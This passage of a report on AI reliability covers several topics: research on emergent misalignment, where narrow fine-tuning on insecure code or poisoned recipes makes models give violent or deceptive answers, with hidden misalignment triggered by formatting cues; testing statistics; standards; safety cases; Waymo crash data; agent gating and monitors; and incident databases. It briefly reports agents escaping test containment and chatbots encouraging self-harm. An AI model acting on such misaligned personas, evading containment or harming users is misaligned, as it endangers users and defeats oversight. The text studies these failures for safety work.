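The size of the effect depends on the questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often a user might notice something wrong, but it is still high for a model whose developers had only changed how it writes code.

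Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model score the endings. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed that sentence by ending the friendship. The version trained on insecure code described making the person beg for their life and then shooting them. GPT-4o again became more misaligned on all six of the researchers' benchmarks. But only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Three others showed it in one run.

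Later studies have found emergent misalignment in other large models and with other training material. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that after narrow training on medical, finance or sports material, 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of answers to questions outside those subjects were misaligned, respectively. The studies used different questions and scoring methods, so these rates do not show that training on finance material causes more misalignment than training on insecure code.

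One explanation is that a model learns how villains and liars talk from its pretraining text, and that narrow training on bad behaviour strengthens those patterns. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open models and found that such training amplified internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening individual features directly made well-behaved models give misaligned answers in up to 62 per cent of cases, and adjusting them in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this is right, the training examples teach the model something about the character it is playing, which affects its answers to every question.

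Schreiber and Goldstein consider the problem avoidable. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in general, so developers can stop training in between. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the performance on the task. The remedy is simple and useful, but to know when to stop, a developer who is changing how a model writes code has to keep testing how it answers questions about betrayal. Developers who use it therefore can't assume that a repair affects only the behaviour it targets. The remedy is also incomplete, because one of the models stopped early behaved like the fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke misalignment.

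Attempts to repair a misaligned model can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original study, mixed harmless conversations into the insecure code used for training. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when asked to format its answers like code, a version trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not remove the effect either.

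In another version of the experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Programmers know that repairs can break other things, so they rerun old tests after every change. In ordinary code, however, they can trace which parts depend on the one they changed, and they can keep parts separate by design. A correction to an alarm clock's snooze button is therefore unlikely to affect unrelated functions.

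### How many clean trials are enough

If testers cannot reason about a model from its parts, they can still run it many times and count the failures. A little arithmetic shows how far that gets them. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without any failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below some value, testers need enough clean trials that a system with that failure probability would have had only a 5 per cent chance of producing them:

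(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure probability could still be 1 in 100.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running at once.

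Aviation engineers met this problem long before modern machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they wrote the earlier paper because some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours.

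In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such figures for any software. They also rejected two ways around the problem. The first, extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, still takes too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program that check each other. If two versions each failed once in 30,000 hours, and did so independently, they would fail together only about once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving that two versions fail independently would require the testing that the method was meant to avoid.

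*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. So this limit is not specific to machine learning.

The old limit also applies to the new technology in self-driving cars. In a 2016 study for RAND, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, the same figure that the rule of three gives. Showing that they are 20 per cent safer than people would take about five billion miles,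 with about 43 deaths expected over that distance, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

That paper also shows that testers can reduce the driving required by using a Bayesian method, which combines the results of the test drives with what engineers already had reason to believe about the car. With this method, 69 million miles without a death can support the same claim as 275 million miles without it, but the result is only as reliable as the earlier evidence.

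The distance is even longer for the recognition software, which has to be much safer than the car as a whole because a fatal accident can have many causes besides a camera that misses a pedestrian. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts the acceptable rate of fatal accidents for this software between a twentieth and a thousandth of the human rate. Even at a twentieth, 275 million miles would become 5.5 billion.

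All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Thirty thousand clean trials on dry roads are poor evidence of how a car will perform in snow, and the experiments with image classifiers suggest that a good record in one condition may be weak evidence about another. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that a car's record of safe miles stops being valid evidence as soon as programmers change the code. In an ordinary program, programmers can sometimes argue that a small change cannot affect the brakes and that most of the record still holds. That argument is much weaker after a model is retrained, and companies retrain models often.

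For the most critical conventional software, engineers have always supplemented testing by reading the code, keeping dangerous functions in small, simple parts, and sometimes proving mathematically that a part meets its specification. A car maker can do this for the program that applies the brakes. But the model that detects whether someone is in the road has no specification to prove anything against and no readable rule to inspect. The car maker therefore depends more heavily on testing than makers of ordinary software do, and has weaker grounds for trusting the results.

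## The case that quality assurance can be adapted to machine learning

Companies put trained models into cars and hospitals anyway, so engineers have tried to keep what they can of their methods. Santhanam found no simple way to define a defect in a trained model, but he still treats the model as another software component. He lists seven activities in ordinary quality management, from handling requirements to monitoring the product in use. He argues that machine learning changes all seven, and that the work must continue as long as the application is in use.

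Most of the adapted methods provide weaker guarantees than traditional quality assurance. For example, a tester who doesn't know the correct output may still know that two outputs can't both be correct. Similarly, a company that can't vouch for its self-driving car in snow can prevent it from operating in those conditions.

### A quality standard that expects mistakes

In June 2023 ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems that extends its list of characteristics for ordinary software. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page from a website for software architects, quotes the standard's main concession, that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". Misclassifying 15 per cent of the minutes does not by itself make a sleep model defective under this standard. But the buyer of a product that will make mistakes needs to know other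 things about it, such as whether anybody can stop it.

The contents list in ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), the European adoption of the standard, shows six additions. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft of a second edition, defines them roughly as follows:

| Addition | The degree to which ... |
|---|---|
| Functional adaptability | the system accurately learns from data or from its own past actions, and uses this in later predictions |
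| User controllability | a user can intervene appropriately and in time |
| Robustness | the system stays correct "under any circumstances" |
| Transparency | the people concerned receive appropriate information about the system |
| Intervenability | an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | the system reduces potential societal or ethical risks |

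The draft warns that a highly adaptable system can make unhelpful outcomes more likely because of its own earlier choices. Predictive policing tools that learn from arrests can have this problem.

No system is robust under all circumstances. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024) accounts for this by telling testers to define a bounded domain of normal conditions, measure robustness there, and then use rare and abnormal events to find where the system breaks.

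The second edition would align the AI quality model with the 2023 list of product characteristics, which gained safety after the first edition came out. The draft also adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services, which covers whether a provider can trace results back to users' needs and adapt the service to them. National standards bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026. The ISO/IEC page *Quality models for AI systems* lists the draft's stage as "close of voting", while arc42 already calls it a final draft. CEN, the European standards committee, lists a publication date of July 2027 for its version.

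Societal and ethical risk mitigation is the item closest to AI ethics and the hardest to measure. In the draft, it includes fairness, accountability, privacy, respect for the rule of law and "promotion of human value", among other things. The 2024 guidance gives no exact measurements or thresholds for any characteristic, because these vary from system to system. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, is supposed to contain a set of measures.

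Some of these things can be measured once somebody has chosen what to compare, such as error rates between groups. But the hospital algorithm that failed to flag sick Black patients predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed a fairness test based on cost. The promotion of human value has no unit of measurement, and a company that has to report a number for it will probably count something easy, such as training courses. The item may be more useful as a prompt for discussion. None of the three Finnish healthcare teams had discussed how its system might affect people, and a team that had to fill in this line would at least have to discuss it.

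### Comparing outputs when nobody knows the right one

Metamorphic testing uses an expected relation between outputs in place of the missing test oracle. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the system on both versions and compares the results.

A tester can detect errors in software that finds pedestrians in camera images without paying anyone to label the images. Suppose the software is given an image 1,000 pixels wide and reports a pedestrian between columns 200 and 260, counted from the left. The tester then mirrors the image. Mirroring moves the pedestrian but doesn't remove them, so the software should now report one between columns 740 and 800. If it finds nobody, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, although the tester does not yet know which. If 300 of 10,000 such pairs disagree, the software has made at least 300 mistakes.

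The same idea works for some ethical requirements. An auditor of the imaginary bank could take an application, change only the applicant's childhood address from a poor district to a rich one, and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can do this without knowing whether the applicant deserves a loan.

A system passes the test if it makes the same mistake both times, as when the detector misses the man with the mattress in both images. The hospital algorithm would have passed a test that changed only a patient's race, because it never used race. The relation can also be wrong. Mirroring a road sign with an arrow, for example, changes the sign's meaning. Somebody also has to think of each relation in advance, as with the contracts of D'Amour and colleagues.

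### Abstaining with a guarantee

A system can also avoid some errors by declining to answer, but it is hard to decide when it should, because a model's own confidence figures may be badly calibrated. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, works even when those figures are poorly calibrated. It gives a list of answers instead of one, and it guarantees how often the list includes the true answer.

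Suppose a hospital has a model that gives probabilities for three findings on a chest X-ray: pneumonia, a tumour, or nothing wrong. The hospital wants to produce a list of likely findings for each patient, and wants that list to include the true finding for at least 90 per cent of patients.

1. It sets aside 99 X-rays with known findings that the developers did not use in training.
2. It gives each X-ray a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true finding. A low score means that the model did well.
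3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Say this is 0.7.
4. For each new patient, it lists every finding that would score 0.7 or less, which means every finding with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives a new patient 0.5 for pneumonia, 0.35 for a tumour and 0.15 for nothing wrong, the list contains pneumonia and a tumour. With *n* set-aside examples and an accepted error rate α, the hospital takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and then

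P(the list contains the true finding) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the true finding is on her list. This chance does not depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model will produce longer lists.

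The guarantee requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new patients would not change the probabilities. This condition fails under distribution shift. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, for example, the new images no longer resemble the set-aside ones, and the guarantee no longer holds until the hospital has collected new examples.

The 90 per cent is also an average, so it would hold even if the list were right for 95 per cent of 800 patients from one group and only 70 per cent of 200 from another. The hospital can calibrate each group separately, but only if it has identified the group and has enough examples from it.

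The guarantee does not cover the natural rule for abstaining, which is to act only when the list has one entry and send all other patients to a radiologist. Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 may have lists without the true finding. If 500 of the 1,000 have single-entry lists, all 100 errors could be among those 500, and the hospital would act on a wrong finding for one in five of them. The hospital therefore has to measure the error rate among single-entry cases separately.

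*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of how established reliability methods apply to AI, counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. ISO/IEC's guidance similarly recommends a backup, such as a manual queue, for low-confidence outputs. This is sensible, but the hospital then needs to report how often the model abstains as well as how often it is wrong.

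### Restricted use and a simple backup

A company can reduce the number of untested situations its system encounters by restricting the conditions in which it may be used. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain or the operating envelope. For a driverless taxi, these might be dry weather, certain mapped streets and speeds below a set limit. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it comes with an operating envelope, a definition of failure and evidence.

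One way to enforce the envelope is to let the complicated component run the system while a simple one monitors it and takes over when necessary. Lui Sha described this approach in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. Engineers can verify the simple component by the old methods because it has a specification and little code.

For a car, the backup could be a program that brakes for anything too close ahead. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is 15²/(2 × 5), or 22.5 metres. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 7.5 metres first. So the program brakes whenever a laser scanner detects a stationary object less than 30 metres ahead. It doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian, so it would brake for the man with the mattress as it would for anyone else.

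The interlocks on the Therac-20 worked on the same principle, keeping the beam off when the software failed. The backup also depends on correct assumptions. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, it would need 120 metres to stop. The backup is therefore verified only for roads with enough grip, and something has to detect the ice. Rain, speed and location are easy to check, but a model may have no sensor that can detect when a scene is unlike its training data.

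A backup also needs a safe action to take. A taxi can usually stop, but a bank cannot make its loan model safe by having a simple program refuse every unusual application, because that would harm families who deserved a loan. Sending those applications to a loan officer is better, if she has the time and authority to decide them.

### Arguing that a system is safe

None of these measures is enough alone, so engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for writing a safety case for a machine-learned component. Each of its six stages produces documents and part of the argument.

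Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden tried adapting quality assurance to machine learning in SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians, and published the complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023).

| AMLAS stage | What the engineers have to argue | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | which safety requirements fall to the learned component | the car must brake if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and only then |
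| Requirements | that measurable targets express those requirements | among others, a limit of 7 per cent on missed pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Data | that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | images from a driving simulator |
| Learning | that the choice of model and training was sound | an existing object detector, trained further on these images |
| Verification | that the model meets its targets on data the developers did not use | separate test images, with results for different kinds of pedestrian |
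| Deployment | that the component still works inside the whole system | a second program rejects images unlike the training data |

A limit of 7 per cent is less alarming than it sounds because it applies to single images, and the camera supplies about ten per second. If misses were independent, the detector would miss the same person five times in a row with a probability of 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million. But whatever hides a pedestrian in one image will usually hide her in the next, so the team also set a target for sequences of images.

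SMIRK shows that a team can complete a safety case for a learned component, from hazard to test result, and publish it for others to criticise. It is weaker evidence that the method makes cars safe, because the system ran only in a simulator and the team kept the range of conditions it had to handle to a minimum. Engineers using AMLAS also take the safety requirements for the whole system as given. If those requirements omit a hazard, as they did for the Mars lander, the system can be dangerous even when the argument about the component is sound.

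A safety case can also be wrong. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 had a written safety analysis that included a probability of one in 100 billion. A reviewer can challenge an explicit argument more easily than a general assurance, but only if the company lets the reviewer see it.

Pan and colleagues recommend a shorter document, a reliability case, and fill one in for driverless test cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They define a failure as a disengagement, when a car leaves autonomous mode, and count 479 at four companies. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7 per cent a month at Cruise and 14 per cent at Pony AI. Waymo's fell by about 2 per cent a month, but the researchers could not distinguish this from no change after allowing for disengagements being more erratic than simple chance would make them. They advise a company in that position to keep monitoring rather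 than report progress. Zoox showed no improvement, but had driven little.

The data are old, and disengagements are not the same as crashes, since a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. The exercise still stops a company from presenting a falling count of disengagements as an improvement without reporting the miles driven. The case also expires when the company changes the model, the data or the tools around it, because the evidence no longer applies.

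### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, restricts where its cars operate and has its own safety case. Its cars have also driven far enough for a comparison with human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars were in significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury.

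The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those that caused injuries were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and those that set off airbags were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98 per cent). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent, though for rare types there may have been too few crashes to detect an increase.

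Waymo updates the figures itself. Waymo's *Safety Impact* gives these rates per million miles, over 271.3 million miles to June 2026:

| Crashes with ... | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| an airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is the most important and the least certain, with about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. A standard confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that self-driving cars would have to cover without any deaths to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. However, the table doesn't show whether there were any deaths, because it counts them together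 with serious injuries.

The reduction in injuries has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found an 80 per cent reduction. This stability gives some reassurance that miles driven on earlier versions of the software still have value as evidence.

The size of the reported safety improvement depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the company reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, because the rates for human drivers are 6.71 and 1.95. Waymo adjusts the benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and acknowledges that this national estimate may not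 fit each city.

An outside study found a smaller but still large reduction in crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that has been submitted to a journal, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only the crashes in federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22 per cent of 736 reports on automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own result.

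Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human one in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the smaller difference in San Francisco may just reflect inconsistent ideas of what people report to the police.

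As that headline indicates, critics also object to the comparison with an average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the results may not show how the cars compare with an attentive, sober person. The average is a reasonable benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because they would replace drivers of all kinds. But a careful driver deciding whether to leave her car at home needs a comparison with attentive, sober drivers, which these studies don't provide.

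*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The study found that autonomous vehicles had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

Differences in the roads are a more serious problem for comparing Waymo with human drivers. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes injure fewer people. Waymo's cars also had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did, which is odd because their sensors mostly do not need light.

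In Waymo's latest figures, rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent and now make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front, according to the IIHS results, so in most of these crashes another driver probably hit the taxi. The figures do not show whether the drivers behind were careless or whether the taxis brake in ways that people fail to predict.

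GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers. The complaint is fair, and Waymo's record is good evidence that a company can make a learned system safer than average human driving within a restricted area. The record does not show which of Waymo's methods made its cars safer, and it does not cover other companies, which do not have to publish their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that the federal system for monitoring such vehicles needs improvement.

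### An agent whose uses nobody can list

A driverless taxi has one job and its crashes are easy to recognise, whereas a general-purpose agent might book a flight and later change a company's payroll program. Pan and colleagues believe the established methods are still a usable foundation for such agents if engineers reinterpret the terms. For example, a repair can mean retraining a model or removing a permission, and use can be measured in hours of work or number of tool uses instead of distance driven, though some methods adapt better than others.

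| Method | For a general-purpose agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | rephrase a task and check that the agent takes equivalent actions | fairly well, one kind of task at a time |
| Conformal prediction | list the possible answers | poorly, since nobody can list them and the mix of tasks keeps changing |
| Operating envelope | limit tools, accounts and permissions instead of roads and weather | well for actions, poorly for purposes |
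| Simple backup | block an action, undo it or ask a person | well where a rule can recognise the harm |
| Safety case | write one for each deployment | in part, and it expires with every change of model or tool |
| Operating record | count failures per hour or per tool use | in principle, but the data do not exist |

The most promising change is to list the actions an agent can take instead of its possible uses. Nobody can foresee everything an insurer's staff will ask an agent to do, but the insurer knows which databases and payment systems the agent can reach. Pan and colleagues want every tool call and outgoing message to pass through an independent gate that the agent cannot alter. They advise companies to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but to restrict its authority as if it were "an untrusted service account".

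Such a gate could stop the agent that closes complaints without settling them, by blocking any closure without a payment or a customer's confirmation on file. It would not catch a polite but misleading letter that persuades the customer to confirm. A series of permitted actions can also add up to something nobody authorised. Pan and colleagues propose a second monitor that checks whole sequences, but it has to judge what the task was meant to achieve, which makes it more complex and harder to verify than the first gate.

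Some failures occur even though no single part is faulty. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Adding a second agent to check the first may not help, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

A system may not stay within the operating limits set for it. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems while the usual safeguards were reduced or switched off. They class these incidents as reliability failures because the agents operated outside the stated test conditions.

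Above all, agents lack a record like Waymo's. Researchers have tested them on simulated tasks and with deliberately inserted faults, and registries collect accounts of failures, but nobody has published failures in real use together with the amount of use, the version and the permissions. Pan and colleagues say that until somebody does, the recommended controls are sound engineering practice whose effect in the field nobody has measured. They suggest that companies begin with tasks in which a person confirms each result, such as extracting information from work orders, and block irreversible actions until they pass a check. Confirmation works only if the person reads each result, which gets harder as the number of work orders grows.

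## What incident records show about malfunction and harm

Most AI systems have no public operating record, so researchers who study how AI harms people usually turn to incident databases, which mostly collect news stories. The recorded harm can come from systems that malfunction, systems that work as designed, or people who misuse them. Misuse has accounted for the largest share of recorded incidents in recent years, but that share depends heavily on what journalists report. The main databases also do not systematically record whether a system met its specification, which makes it hard to separate harm caused by malfunctions from harm caused by systems that worked as designed.

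### Who counts what

The AI Incident Database lists alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors turn them into entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026, the last of which is number 1618.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which has about 18,935 entries, more than ten times as many. The monitor also counts hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort the news stories, and an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry.

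The number of entries in an AI incident monitor can considerably overstate the number of separate incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched one monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

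The tracker behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* collects no incidents of its own. It uses a language model to label 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity. Successive attempts to label that database by intent have given very different results:

| Coding | Incidents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early coding in the database | 100 | 72% accidents, 4% deliberate or expected, 24% unclear |
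| MIT's categories, as the database shows them | 988 | 57% unintentional, 42% intentional, 1% other |
| MIT's tracker, older version | about 1,200 | 51% intentional |
| MIT's tracker, current version | 1,600 | about half intentional |

The coding rules differ, but the incidents have also changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. In the older version of the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors were behind 35 per cent of all incidents but 57 per cent of those from 2025.

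Booth (2026) says in TIME that reported incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, the number of reported malfunctions falls only if their share of incidents shrinks by more than a third each year, so a smaller share does not by itself show that systems malfunction less often than they used to.

### Labels that do not match the dispute

Intent is also a poor guide to whether a system worked. MIT's categories define intentional risks as "expected outcomes from pursuing a specific goal", which covers more than malice. If a company automates its call centre and dismisses the staff, the job losses count as intentional because they were expected. An unintentional incident can come from a broken system or from one that did exactly what its designers asked.

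The more detailed labels help a little. Of the 988 incidents, 253 (26 per cent) involved a lack of capability or robustness, the largest subcategory. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation came next with 193 (20 per cent), followed by unfair discrimination with 115 and false or misleading information with 105. But each incident gets only one such label. The hospital algorithm that overlooked sick Black patients would probably count as discrimination, and so might a face recognition system that often misidentifies Black people. The label would not show that the first predicted its target accurately while the second makes errors.

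The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. The labels on its entries cover matters such as industry, type of harm and people affected, but similarly do not show which of the three was responsible.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, come closer to answering the question. They took 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. Two of the researchers coded them by hand, using the taxonomy of functional failures by Raji and colleagues as a starting point, and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. An incident could have several causes. The most common were these:

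| Cause | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud with a faked video | 198 | 40% |
| Developers' collection and use of data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as cheating in coursework | 80 | 16% |
| False statements that the system presented as fact | 56 | 11% |
| Failure to meet users' expectations, such as gibberish | 36 | 7% |
| Poor training data | 25 | 5% |
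| Users who failed to check professional work | 23 | 5% |

Problems from development and testing, the group closest to malfunction, contributed to 118 incidents (24 per cent). Data collection and unwelcome use can do harm even when the model works perfectly, as when a company copies an artist's pictures without permission to train it. These two causes account for 17 to 33 per cent of the incidents, depending on how often they occurred together. Malfunctions and harm from working systems therefore have roughly similar shares of generative AI incidents, and malicious use has a larger share than either.

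The figures may overstate harm, because the researchers assumed the worst when a report did not establish it. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. The researchers coded the case as if the decision was wrong, although the dog may have been too ill to save.

The pattern of harm also varies with the type of AI. Li and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, which found that most harms were not malicious and mainly affected the person using the system. In the generative AI incidents, most of the people harmed had not used the system, as when someone becomes the subject of a fake pornographic video.

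### Harm that never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages an incident has to pass before it becomes a database entry: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the report has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. Losses compound across these stages. If two kinds of harm were equally common, but one had an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage and the other 50 per cent, about 26 per cent of the first kind and under 2 per cent of the second would end up in the database. The first would therefore look about 17 times as common.

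A fatal crash involving a driverless car is easy to notice, and a regulator will probably investigate it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such events with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only a rejection, nobody can afford to sue, and the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. The resulting reporting bias particularly affects evidence about systems that work as designed, because their harm is often spread over many people and has no obvious starting point.

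Some malfunctions are also missing from the databases. Companies have little reason to publish problems they find during development, and Li and colleagues expect people to conceal unauthorised use of AI at work. Deepfakes, by contrast, are easy to understand and make good stories, so the databases may overstate the share of incidents that involve misuse.

The editors' interests also affect the numbers. While looking into reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched for earlier cases there. As a result, 14 of the 25 political incidents in the summer roundup concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also measures attention, by sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of media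 coverage.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how dangerous AI is without a count of how often people use it. Waymo can divide its crashes by miles driven, but most AI companies publish nothing comparable. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate both numbers for conversations in which American users asked chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
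|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

If the estimates are right, each conversation became safer, but more people received a bad answer because far more people used chatbots. The middle row alone therefore doesn't show that chatbots became more dangerous. The estimates rest on a few figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT and on the assumption that other chatbots and their users behave similarly. After allowing for this uncertainty, the model gave a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10 per cent probability that harm per conversation had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

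### Three questions about a case

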